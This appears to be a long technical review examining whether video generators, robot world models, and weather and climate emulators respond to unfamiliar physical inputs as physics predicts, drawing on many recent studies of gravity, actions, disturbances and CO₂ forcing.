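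Khanbayov and Kurban used simpler scenes in *PhysWeep*, where one object moves under one law. They varied six quantities, including gravity from 1.6 to 25 m/s² and the bounciness of a ball. Bounciness is the ratio e of the ball's speed just after a bounce to its speed just before, and the ball rises again to e² times its previous height. A ball with e = 0.6 should regain 36% of its height. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter produced balls with e between 0.97 and 1.00 whatever value the prompt specified, so the balls regained at least 94% of their height. This result comes from only a few videos, because most of the balls did not move clearly enough to measure.

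In the earlier example of falling balls, the acceleration depended on the random seed and not on the request. Averaging the two seeds would give about 9.25 m/s², which is close to Earth's gravity, although no ball fell at that rate. To avoid being misled by such averages, Khanbayov and Kurban calculated how much of the variation came from the seed. The seed accounted for 92% of it for CogVideoX's falling balls but only 34% for DynamiCrafter's. It clearly determined the motion in five of the eight combinations of model and quantity that had enough data.

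Showing the effect of gravity in images did not help either. When DynamiCrafter received two frames of a falling ball, with the ball's height in the second frame depending on gravity, the balls in its videos showed almost no gravitational acceleration at any setting. All three generators in *PhysWeep* are older than the best ones in FlipTest, and *PhysWeep*'s plain scenes may have been unfamiliar to them.

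Further training can weaken such tendencies. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, small trained additions called gravity adapters corrected the acceleration of falling balls and reduced the differences between seeds. They also worked for balls on slopes of 30 to 75 degrees. In the earlier *PhysEditWorld* example, the motion followed the requested gravity after training but fitted constant acceleration only moderately well (average R² rose from 0.07 to 0.57).

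Neither *PhysResponse* nor *PhysWeep* reversed the direction of gravity. Reversing it would be a useful addition, because a ball that rises when it should fall is easy to recognise without estimating an acceleration.

### The same ball on a different track

In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine generators on more than 5,000 videos of a ball rolling along a track or bouncing off flat plates. They kept gravity and the ball's starting position fixed and changed the visible track, the wording of the prompt or the length of the clip.

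Some tracks had a barrier higher than the ball's starting point. Without friction, a ball that starts from rest at height h₀ has, at height h, a speed v given by

v² = 2g(h₀ − h),

where g is here the effective acceleration for a rolling ball, somewhat less than in free fall. The right side is negative if h is greater than h₀, so the ball can never climb above its starting height. In the generated videos, it crossed 43 of 49 such barriers, although the prompt said only that the ball moved along the track under gravity.

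On a wavy downhill track, the generated balls sped up and slowed down with the waves. A real ball is fastest near the bottom of each valley, because it gains speed all the way down. In eight of the nine generators, the ball was fastest 15 to 41 degrees earlier in the 360-degree wave cycle, while the track was still descending. It also gained at most about a third of the expected speed from the overall slope. Uniform slow motion cannot explain this, since it would weaken the effects of the waves and the overall slope equally.

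Li and colleagues describe the motion better with a rule that has a short memory:

dv/dt = −g × (slope of the track) − b(v − v₀).

The last term pulls the speed back to a preferred value v₀. If b is zero, the rule conserves energy. If b is large, earlier slopes soon stop affecting the ball's speed, which then depends mainly on the slope beneath it. The fitted memory times, 1/b, were between 0.07 and 0.74 seconds. A ball that follows this rule can keep rolling over a high barrier because the pull toward v₀ replaces the energy it loses on the way up. The rule still left noticeable errors for four of the generators, so it only approximates their output, and the study does not show that the networks calculate it.

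In another scene, the ball bounced off three plates above a tray. When the prompt described the ball coming to rest in the tray, it did so in 98% to 100% of the videos from six of the seven generators that kept the scene intact. Li and colleagues then took each ball's position and velocity after its last correct bounce (or after it left the ramp) and continued the motion in a simulator. Depending on the generator, 24% to 86% of the balls would have reached the tray, so the prompt apparently steered the others there.

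Removing the outcome from the prompt lowered the success rate by 33 to 96 percentage points, but the balls also moved more slowly, and many clips ended before the balls stopped. Among the clips in which they did stop, only two generators still had a clear drop. The simulator comparison is therefore the better evidence that the stated outcome affected where the ball went. It also suggests a problem for FlipTest, whose prompts mention both possible outcomes, because even a neutral mention of falling might make a fall more likely in both frames.

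Three of the four generators in this test also stretched the motion almost in proportion to the clip's length. For a given distance, gravity is inversely proportional to the square of the fall time, so if a ball takes 8/3 times as long to fall in an 8-second clip as in a 3-second one, gravity appears (8/3)² ≈ 7.1 times weaker. Li and colleagues measured a factor of 5.6 to 7.3. An absolute value, such as the 11.8 m/s² that MiniMax-H3 produced for the Moon in *PhysResponse*, may therefore partly reflect the clip's length. But clip length cannot explain why the measured gravity did not follow the requested gravity when the length stayed the same.

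### Requests for impossible events

A prompt can also describe something that contradicts nearly all of a generator's training videos. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 53 prompts that break the normal connection between sight and sound, such as a cat that opens its mouth and barks. The leading commercial models' scores fell by 45% to 69% on these prompts. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) found that models often failed at impossible requests by producing a more "reasonable" version of the scene.

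*T2VPhysBench* (2025) tested ten older generators, and all of them scored poorly on impossible events. The paper concludes that the models rely on memorised patterns, because a model with genuine physical reasoning should also be able to show a law being broken. This does not follow, because a generator with accurate learned dynamics might also fail if those dynamics outweigh the text. Its user could still fairly complain, since the prompt is an instruction and not an unreliable measurement, but the failure would not be evidence against a world model.

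The barrier videos make this defence less convincing for current generators, which violated energy conservation without being asked to. A preference for familiar-looking events fits both results better than strict adherence to physics. Some failures may have a simpler cause, because generators also struggle with sudden events that are physically possible. In a separate test of 12 models, *PhyWorldBench* reports success on 22.1% of prompts for abrupt changes, compared with 42.1% for softened versions. One generator, for example, left a glass intact when it should have broken.

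A video that follows an unusual request can still be physically implausible. In the robot scenes where the text contradicted an object's appearance, Milkey and colleagues found that 28 of 119 videos showed the property stated in the text. People judged 15 of those 28 physically implausible in some other respect.

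## World models given actions their training data never showed

A robot's world model is usually action-conditioned, meaning that it receives an action as well as an observation. It predicts the next camera image from the current one and a command, such as moving the gripper 2 cm to the left. In planning, a program runs many sequences of actions through the model, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. Engineers can also train or evaluate a robot's policy, the part that chooses its actions, by letting it act inside the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did in their "dream". This costs much less than using a real robot.

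Choosing plans or evaluating policies with a world model requires the model to predict different outcomes for different actions. If it predicts the same outcome for every action, all plans and policies look equally good.

### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Training data for these models often come from people or programs that already perform a task well. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain why this can teach a model to ignore the action. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π(a | s) the probability that the recorded experts choose a in state s. Averaging over the experts' choices gives

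T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

The left side no longer contains the action, so it is a forecast from the state alone. If the experts nearly always take the same action in a given state, this forecast is almost as accurate on their data as the true law.

Suppose that 98% of recorded drivers turn left at a junction, the other 2% turn right, and every car ends up in the street its driver chose. Then

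T^π(left street | junction) = 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98.

A model that has learned only this average predicts the left-hand street with 98% probability, which matches the recordings. If a planner then gives the model a right turn as the action, the model still predicts the left-hand street with 98% probability, although the car would certainly end up in the right-hand one.

The few right turns, 2% of the total, train the model only weakly to use the action. Suppose it has to output the car's position, with the left street at −10 m and the right street at +10 m, and training minimises the squared error. If the model ignores the action, its best output is the average position, −9.6 m, and its mean squared error is 0.98 × 0.4² + 0.02 × 19.6² = 7.84 m². If half of the drivers had turned each way, this error would have been 100 m², so learning what the action does would have reduced the error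 by about 13 times as much. If every driver had turned left, learning it would not have reduced the error at all.

A model that has never seen a right turn at one junction could still learn what the command means from right turns at other junctions. Nam and colleagues tested whether models can combine familiar positions and actions in this way. In one of their training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, so recorded agents that are far from the block nearly always move towards it. In the test task, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. Every position and action in the test is familiar, but moving away from the block is rare in the training data.

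Researchers measured how strongly a trained model responded to actions by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and averaging the change in the model's internal activations. In all four environments they examined, the response was weaker where the experts' behaviour was narrower.

However, a weak response is correct when the action has little real effect, and this score does not compare the model's response with the true effect.

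Training on narrow behaviour also doesn't force a model to ignore actions. Nam and colleagues trained other predictors on the same expert data but gave them exact positions instead of images. When they used these predictors for planning, the agent avoided the block at least as successfully as it had pushed the block in the original task. Part of the image-based models' failure therefore probably comes from reading unfamiliar images. Even with exact positions, planning got worse in tasks that involved contact, such as pushing the block away from its target, and forecast errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as in the original tasks.

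### Measuring the true effect of an action first

A model may also seem to ignore an action because the action had no visible effect. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, checked for this with a simulation of soft discs and bars that an actuator pushes. The test copies the simulator's complete state, then runs one copy with the recorded command and another with a command from a different recording. It compares the two runs first in the simulated particles, then in the images, and only then in the network's predictions.

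In 41.5% of 3,000 comparisons, the two commands produced identical next images, although the particles had moved differently. The median difference in position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. A network that learns from such images cannot be expected to distinguish the two commands. Reversing the force moved the particles more than swapping the command did, but it left even more of the images identical (52%). Waiting longer helped only a little, because the simulator damps motion quickly. After five steps, about a third of the images were still identical.

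Subramanian looked at the 579 comparisons with the most visible differences. The network encodes each image as 128 numbers and predicts the numbers for the next image. Swapping the command changed this prediction far less than it changed the encoding of the true next image. The median ratio of the squared changes was 0.005 for one trained network and 0.022 for another, so the predictions changed only about 7% and 15% as much as they should have.

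The networks did respond to changes in the encoding of the current image. Subramanian kept the command fixed and shifted that encoding in a random direction, by as much as the command should have shifted the next image's encoding. The predictions changed about 14 and 7 times as much as they had for the swapped command. This control is imperfect because the encodings of real images varied mainly along two to five of the 128 dimensions, so a random shift produces an encoding unlike any from training, and the network may respond to it unusually strongly.

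The networks probably ignored the commands because using them hardly improved their predictions. Supplying the wrong command changed the one-step error by at most 0.04%. Subramanian also trained four networks without action input, and two of them made better ten-step forecasts than their counterparts with actions. Narrow expert behaviour cannot explain why the networks ignored the commands, since the simulator drew a new command every three observations.

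A model's response to a changed action can have the right size but the wrong direction. Suppose that replacing a push to the left with a push to the right should move an object's final position 10 cm to the right, but the model predicts a shift of 10 cm to the left. The ratio of the sizes of the two changes is 1, yet a planner that relies on this model will choose the wrong push. Multiplying the ratio by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true changes reveals the error, because the result is 1 for a correct response, 0 for no response and −1 for a reversed one. Subramanian recommends comparing directions but, like Nam and colleagues, measured only sizes.

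### Comparing generated motion with the robot's true motion

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, compared the generated motion itself with the true motion, which takes direction into account. They assembled 1,750 sequences of actions for 50 simulated tasks with two robot arms. The sequences were of five kinds:

- actions recorded from an expert
- expert actions transferred to a different starting state
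- expert actions with small changes
- actions chosen by a trained policy
- actions drawn from everything the robot can do

The researchers ran each action sequence in a simulator to produce a video of the true outcome, including when the robot failed at its task. Each world model then generated a video from the same starting image and actions. A separate network estimated the positions and rotations of the grippers in both videos. On the true videos, its average errors were 3.3 mm and 1.4 degrees.

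The path error is the average distance between the generated and true paths, with differences in rotation converted into distance. The calculation first stretches the paths in time to match, so a gripper that follows the right path at the wrong speed gets little or no penalty. A second score also counts visual failures, such as an arm that breaks up or disappears, by giving each one a fixed error of 0.3 m.

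Chen and colleagues tested six models trained only on expert actions. All six did worse on the other four kinds of action. Their path errors rose by 10 to 35 mm, and the share of videos with visual failures rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points.

These increases do not show that the models ignored the actions, because a gripper can miss the true path in many ways. One could test whether they did by also measuring how close the generated path comes to the one an expert would have taken from the same state. Comparing its distances from the expert's path and the commanded path would give an input weight for the action.

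One example suggests that the models tend to reproduce expert behaviour. In a task where a robot had to empty a cup into a bin, a policy chose actions that failed to pick up the cup. The cup stayed where it was in the simulator, but the world model showed the robot lifting and emptying it. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with a bias towards the successes in the expert data.

Such a bias matters if engineers train a policy on the generated videos, because failed actions then look successful. When Chen and colleagues tried an existing training method of this kind on another task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. They attribute the decline to unreliable videos, but did not measure the effects of ignored actions and visual failures separately.

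### Training on more varied actions

More varied training data should help if narrow behaviour is the problem. Chen and colleagues added slightly altered expert actions, transferred actions, policy actions and a broad range of other feasible actions to the training data. This reduced the path errors of all six models by 21% to 47% and made visual failures less common. But the new data covered the same kinds of action as the test, so the improvement shows that the models can learn about actions they encounter in training and is little evidence of how they handle other unfamiliar actions.

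Chen and colleagues also built WorldSync, a model with two additional training tasks. In the first, a small added network predicts the grippers' future positions and rotations from the video model's internal activations. The small network does not receive the actions, so the activations have to contain the resulting motion.

The second task uses pairs of recordings that start from the same image but continue with different actions. The difference between the model's two predictions has to match the difference between the two recordings. A model that ignores the action makes the same prediction for both, so its error equals the full difference between the recordings.

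Ordinary training on both recordings already penalises this mistake, but less directly. If the model's errors on the two recordings are e₁ and e₂, their mean square is

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 = ((e₁ + e₂)/2)² + ((e₁ − e₂)/2)².

The last term is the error from getting the difference wrong. In most videos it is probably small compared with other errors, such as those in the background and lighting. The paired task gives this term more weight without adding new information.

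On ten of the tasks, each addition reduced the path error:

| Training | Path error |
|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 31.4 mm |
| Varied actions | 20.4 mm |
| Varied actions and paired recordings | 17.6 mm |
| Varied actions and gripper prediction | 17.2 mm |
| All three | 13.8 mm |

More varied actions account for over half of the total improvement. On all 50 tasks, WorldSync scored 23.4 mm on the measure that includes visual failures, only slightly better than the 23.7 mm of the best other model after training on varied actions. Another of these models, Cosmos-Predict2.5, had a lower path error than WorldSync.

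Varied training data alone are not enough if the network receives the action in an unsuitable form. Chen and colleagues compared nine ways of supplying actions to the same video network, trained on the same data. The best method used the action to rescale and shift the activations in every block, and had a path error of 13.7 mm on four tasks. The second best had an error of 23.9 mm, and the other seven 30 to 34 mm.

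Finally, Chen and colleagues used WorldSync to train policies for four tasks on real robots. They compared it with CtrlWorld, one of the six earlier models, trained on expert actions. Final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync. For example, the success rate for putting pens into a holder rose from 72% to 88% with WorldSync but fell to 64% with CtrlWorld. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the gap between 88% and 64% is six successes. The two world models also differ in design, training data and training tasks, so the comparison cannot show which remedy helped the robots.

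### Training on what would have happened

A recording contains the outcome of the action that the robot took, but not the outcomes of the alternatives. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, used a simulator to supply some of these missing outcomes. Their network observes a simple simulated system whose velocity is hidden, and its internal state changes according to a matrix

H(a) = H₀ + aH₁,

where the action a is a whole number from −2 to 2. H₀ determines how the state changes when a is zero, and H₁ determines what the action adds. Comparing the sizes of the two matrices therefore indicates how much the network uses the action. After ordinary training on recorded sequences, H₁ was only about 3% as large as H₀.

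Radha and Goktas then changed the training targets. They restarted the simulator from its current state with a new, randomly chosen sequence of actions and trained the network to predict the outcome. H₁ became about as large as H₀ (a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.15 over three training runs).

They explain the original failure by pointing out that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the network can match it without using the action. This explanation is incomplete, because the part of the network that makes the prediction does not receive the recorded future. If the actions varied freely and had visible effects, ignoring them would still make its predictions worse. Ignoring them would barely affect the predictions if the earlier observations already revealed the actions, or if the encoder that turns the recorded future into a target had learned to leave out the actions' effects.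 The encoder can learn to do this because it is trained together with the predictor.

Radha and Goktas tested the retrained network by withholding the final observation and using the network's predicted state to determine whether the hidden velocity would be positive after five steps. They gave the network the correct actions, the correct actions shuffled, wrong actions, or no actions.

| Actions supplied | Accuracy |
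|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% |
| None | 73.3% |
| Shuffled | 68.5% |
| Wrong | 63.9% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 53%. Because the test compares each answer with the true outcome, it also provides evidence about whether the network responds to actions in the right direction. If its response were reversed, the correct actions would make it less accurate than no actions. But the correct actions added only 3.7 percentage points, so most of the network's accuracy did not depend on them.

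The new targets were not enough for a standard type of recurrent network. After Radha and Goktas trained one on them, it gave the same answer in every case, whatever the actions. Recurrent networks can use actions in this task, since one trained directly to answer the question reached 96% with the correct actions and 87% with wrong ones. The failure therefore came from this combination of network and training method.

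This remedy also requires a simulator that can restart from any state. A real robot would have to return itself and every object it has moved to almost the same starting position before trying a different action.

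## A weather model given idealised disturbances

Meteorologists can't restart the real weather and change one thing, so they experiment in simulators. They start from a quiet atmosphere, add a single disturbance and compare what develops with theory. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments of this kind on Pangu-Weather, a transformer that forecasts global weather.

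Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running a physics-based forecast model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Because the data are only partly simulated, nobody knows the exact law behind them, unlike with simulated orbits, so a tester has to compare the network with theory or with other models.

The network's input and output are maps of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at the surface and 13 levels above it. Four separately trained versions step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours respectively.

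### Holding the average atmosphere still

Hakim and Masanam started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, x̄. Averaging removes individual storms, so x̄ is smoother than any state in the training data. The network would normally move away from x̄ by itself, which would hide the effect of a small disturbance, so they subtracted this drift at every step. If N is the network and x(t) the state at step t, then

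x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where f is an optional steady push, such as heating. If x(t) = x̄ and f = 0, the right side is just x̄, and the atmosphere stays still. Anything that develops must therefore come from the disturbance.

They kept the disturbances local because physics limits how fast their effects can spread. Nothing in the network's training imposes such a limit, so they expected a local change to affect the whole globe immediately.

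### Four disturbances

One experiment heated the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day. According to a standard theory by Matsuno and Gill, steady heating near the equator draws in low-level wind along the equator and creates a rotating low-pressure area on each side of it, near the western end of the heating. Heating also sends planetary waves, alternating areas of high and low pressure thousands of kilometres wide, towards higher latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced the winds, the low-pressure areas and the waves. The waves appeared in both hemispheres and were larger in the northern one, where it was winter and the winds guide such waves better.

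Hakim and Masanam measured the waves by the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its sea-level value. The largest changes in this height exceeded 100 m after 20 days. The contour spacing on their maps, a rough guide to the size of the waves, grew from 0.3 m on day 5 to 20 m on day 20. This is a 67-fold increase, while the total heat supplied by the source only quadrupled, so the winds probably amplified the waves. Without the same experiment in a physics-based model, it is hard to tell whether the network's amplification is accurate.

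Another experiment added a trough, an area of low pressure several kilometres up, to the winter atmosphere east of Japan. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and often begin below such a trough. A surface low should form to the east of the trough and deepen until the two line up vertically. New highs and lows should also appear further east, because the disturbance as a whole spreads faster than the trough moves.

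By day 2, the trough had reached the central Pacific and a surface low had formed to its east. By day 4, the low was almost directly below the trough, and the front of the disturbance had reached western North America. Smaller storms resembling polar lows, which form when cold air crosses warmer water, appeared behind the main one. With the average summer atmosphere, the storm was much weaker and there were no polar lows.

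The next experiment started from a state that hardly ever occurs in the real atmosphere. Away from the equator, the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation balances the pressure force on large-scale winds, so they blow along lines of equal pressure instead of straight towards low pressure (geostrophic balance). Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa height by 100 m at one point, and by less around it, but left the wind, temperature and all other levels unchanged. The air should start to move towards the low, turn right (in the northern hemisphere) and partly fill the low before balance returns.

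| Time | Height change at the centre | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | None added |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | −74 m | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | −58 m | Almost along the height contours |

On the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the wind headed straight for the centre of the low and turned more slowly.

Finally, Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure areas of various strengths in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Hurricanes draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and a low-pressure area probably has to reach a certain strength before it can grow into one. In Pangu-Weather, lows weaker than about 5 hPa didn't intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. The storms curved around the Atlantic's usual area of high pressure, and the stronger ones took a more northerly path,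 as theory predicts. When the researchers removed the water vapour from the starting state, a low that had grown into a hurricane decayed instead.

### How far the results support learned physics

Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics" in all four experiments. They had initially expected an immediate global response, and its absence makes their conclusion more convincing. But they chose the experiments subjectively and compared the results with published theory and simulations, not with a physics-based model given the same disturbances. The results agree with the published work mostly on which features appear, where and in what order.

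The experiments also differ in how well they exclude case-based generalization. To create the Pacific trough and the Atlantic lows, Hakim and Masanam used ERA5 to calculate the winds, temperatures and humidity that usually accompany low pressure in those places. The background was unusually smooth, but the disturbances were typical, so the network had seen many similar storms develop. The hurricane without water vapour is a more unusual input, but a network could predict the outcome correctly just by having learned that hurricanes and dry air don't occur together.

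The unbalanced low is the best evidence, because ERA5 contains few if any similar cases. Separate networks also produced the 1-, 3- and 6-hour forecasts, yet their outputs fit together as stages of one process.

### Disturbances too small to see on a weather map

In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow first in small, fast processes such as thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which the growth rate doesn't depend on the error's size.

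*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the four versions of Pangu-Weather by running several forecasts from slightly different starting states and measuring how far apart the winds drifted. In the 24-hour version, tiny differences grew slowly, at the same rate as larger ones. In the 1-hour version, tiny differences grew much faster, almost as they do in a physics-based model. But the 1-hour version's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, so some of the rapid growth may be unphysical.

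Networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained purely on the output of a climate simulator, PlaSim, also lacked the butterfly effect, so ERA5's blending of observations with simulation doesn't explain its absence. They traced the cause using a simpler system of equations, Lorenz 96, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, recorded at every tenth time step, made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on all the variables at every step showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

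Weather data always leave out small, fast processes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on such data learns how these processes affect the large scales on average, but not the rapid errors they cause. Pangu-Weather can therefore respond realistically to a trough 2,000 km in radius yet unrealistically to a tiny error.

They also trained networks to predict the weather backwards. On ERA5, a backward network stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network. A physics-based simulation breaks down quickly when run backwards because tiny errors grow very fast, as in the reversed Lorenz system. The backward networks for Lorenz 96 also broke down when their training data included all scales, so the missing small scales again explain the difference. In preliminary tests, even the successful backward networks eventually became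 unstable or unphysical in long runs. This fits Lu's result that no stable network can generate the exact reverse of certain chaotic motions forever.

Newer weather models produce many possible forecasts from one starting state by adding random noise internally. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than WorldSync, compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with those of a physics-based model. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to larger ones over five days, as they should. But in NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, differences about 400 km across started more than ten times weaker than in the physics-based model and did not catch up. In the other three, differences of this size were already near their maximum at the start, so the experiment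 shows little about how they would grow from a tiny error. The experiment also used only one start date.

### Storms stronger than those in the training data

The seeded hurricanes don't show whether a network can produce a storm more intense than any it has trained on. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), Subel and Zanna summarise earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues in which learned weather models reproduced extremes within the range of their training data but failed to extrapolate beyond it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the models can sometimes forecast an event new to one region by drawing on similar events elsewhere.

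*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The models in operational use outperformed a physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their storms stayed close in intensity to those in ERA5 even after fine-tuning on a different set of weather analyses, so ERA5 seems to have had a lasting influence on storm intensity.

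One can also search for a disturbance that produces an extreme storm, which is a form of input reconstruction. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which travelled north over the Atlantic. By making small changes to the initial conditions, they got a weather model to turn the storm west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Some storms in the training data may be deeper still, and the search could have exploited an error in the model. Running a physics-based model from the same initial conditions would help check for such an error. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) proposes a similar check, which finds the changes that grow fastest in the learned model FuXi and inserts them into the physics-based model WRF.

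### Warming the sea

Climate emulators are networks that imitate climate simulators over years or decades. Many train only on simulator output, so a tester can get the correct answer by running the original simulator with the same disturbance. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and takes sea-surface temperature as an input, which the tester can change.

In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) warmed and cooled 109 patches of ocean, one at a time, by up to 2 °C and measured how the balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere changed. Warming the tropical western Pacific should make the Earth lose more heat to space. Warming the sea off the west coast of South America should have the opposite effect, because it reduces the low clouds that reflect sunlight.

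They tested three versions of ACE. The one trained on ERA5 gave a map similar to the average of five physics-based models, but with weaker local effects. One of the two trained on simulators reproduced the general structure, while the other gave a much noisier map. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (*Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, 2025) likewise found that a later version agreed qualitatively with a physics-based model but differed in the details.

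Van Loon and colleagues averaged the sensitivities from the warm and the cold runs. If a change of T degrees alters the radiation by aT + bT², the sensitivity is a + 2b for a warming of 2 °C and a − 2b for a cooling of 2 °C, so their average is a. The averaged maps therefore contain only the part of the response that changes sign when the disturbance does. An emulator could reproduce this part correctly and still underestimate the difference in sensitivity between warming and cooling.

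Warming the whole ocean at once caused a more serious failure. The paper that introduced the second version, *ACE2* (2024), reported that the model responded incorrectly to a warmer sea if the carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration stayed the same. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), Clark, Arcomano and colleagues studied a version trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020, when sea temperature and CO₂ rose together. When they warmed the sea by 4 °C without changing the CO₂, the air over the ocean warmed only slightly and the land cooled, whereas the land warmed in the original simulator.

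This is a conflict test between two inputs, and the network relied too heavily on CO₂. It did so again when the sea warmed as it had historically but CO₂ stayed at its 1979 level. The network's air temperature then rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020. Another version had been trained on settled climates with one, two and four times the recent CO₂ concentration. When CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, its lower atmosphere reached the state of the settled, much warmer climate in about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly begun to warm. The network had learned which conditions occur together instead of what each one does, like the generator that sped up slow blue balls because blue balls had been fast in training.

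Clark and colleagues then created simulations in which the sea warmed steadily by 1 °C per year while CO₂ jumped to a random level every 30 days. A network trained partly on these runs responded to the 4 °C warming with a typical error of 0.22 °C. A network of the same design, trained on the same number of simulated years but without the new runs, improved only partly on the older version, so the new runs were needed for the full improvement. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) tests a remedy that needs no new simulations, which is to hide some of the inputs during training so that the network can't always rely on the same one. The paper reports better results on unfamiliar climates when the global average is also removed from the data.

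An emulator's response can also have the right pattern but be too weak. Subel and Zanna trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then gave it the sunlight, winds and surface heating of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. Almost all temperatures and salinities stayed within the training range. The emulator reproduced the large-scale changes near the surface, including the seasonal ones, but underestimated their size and missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. Its accuracy on the training climate was a poor predictor of how well it responded to the changed conditions.

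### Heating the air everywhere at once

The air constantly loses heat by radiation, and condensing water vapour replaces most of that heat. Extra CO₂ reduces this loss in the lower atmosphere, so less vapour needs to condense, and rainfall should decrease within days, long before the ocean warms. Removing CO₂ should increase rainfall.

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, tested this on a version of ACE that was trained only on simulations with constant CO₂ and did not take CO₂ as an input. They used a physics-based radiation program to calculate the heating from CO₂ at 0.5 to 8 times the normal concentration, and added it to the emulator's temperatures at every step. They ran 96 month-long forecasts for each concentration and compared them with the original simulator.

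The standard ACE predicted that rainfall would rise when CO₂ rose, but it should have fallen. The heating was only about 0.1 °C per day, far less than the changes that passing weather causes, but it affected the whole globe at once, which never happened in the training data. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate warm air with rain because the tropics are both warm and rainy. They built a version that calculates rainfall at each location only from the air above it and its immediate neighbours. Trained on the same data, this version got the direction and approximate size of the global change right.

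They also used a simpler disturbance for which the answer follows from an energy budget. Suppose the lower atmosphere warms by h °C per day and the stratosphere cools by the same amount. The cooling cancels the heating of an equal mass of air, which leaves about 7,200 kg of heated air above each square metre. Since 1 kg of air needs 1,005 joules to warm by 1 °C, the extra heat is

7,200 × 1,005 × h / 86,400 ≈ 84h watts per square metre,

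where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. In the simulator, condensation supplies about 81% of the heat that the air receives from the surface through evaporation and direct contact. If this share stays the same, rainfall has to fall by 2.3 to 2.6 mm per day for each degree of daily heating, depending on how much of the vapour turns to ice. For h = 0.1, that is roughly 0.25 mm out of a global average of about 3.3 mm. The modified emulator's response fell within this range, while the standard one's did not.

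Mahesh and colleagues had used some runs with quadrupled CO₂ to choose the new design, so its success at that concentration is not fully independent evidence. The modified emulator correctly produced more rain with halved CO₂, where the heating changes sign, even though they had used no such runs to choose the design.
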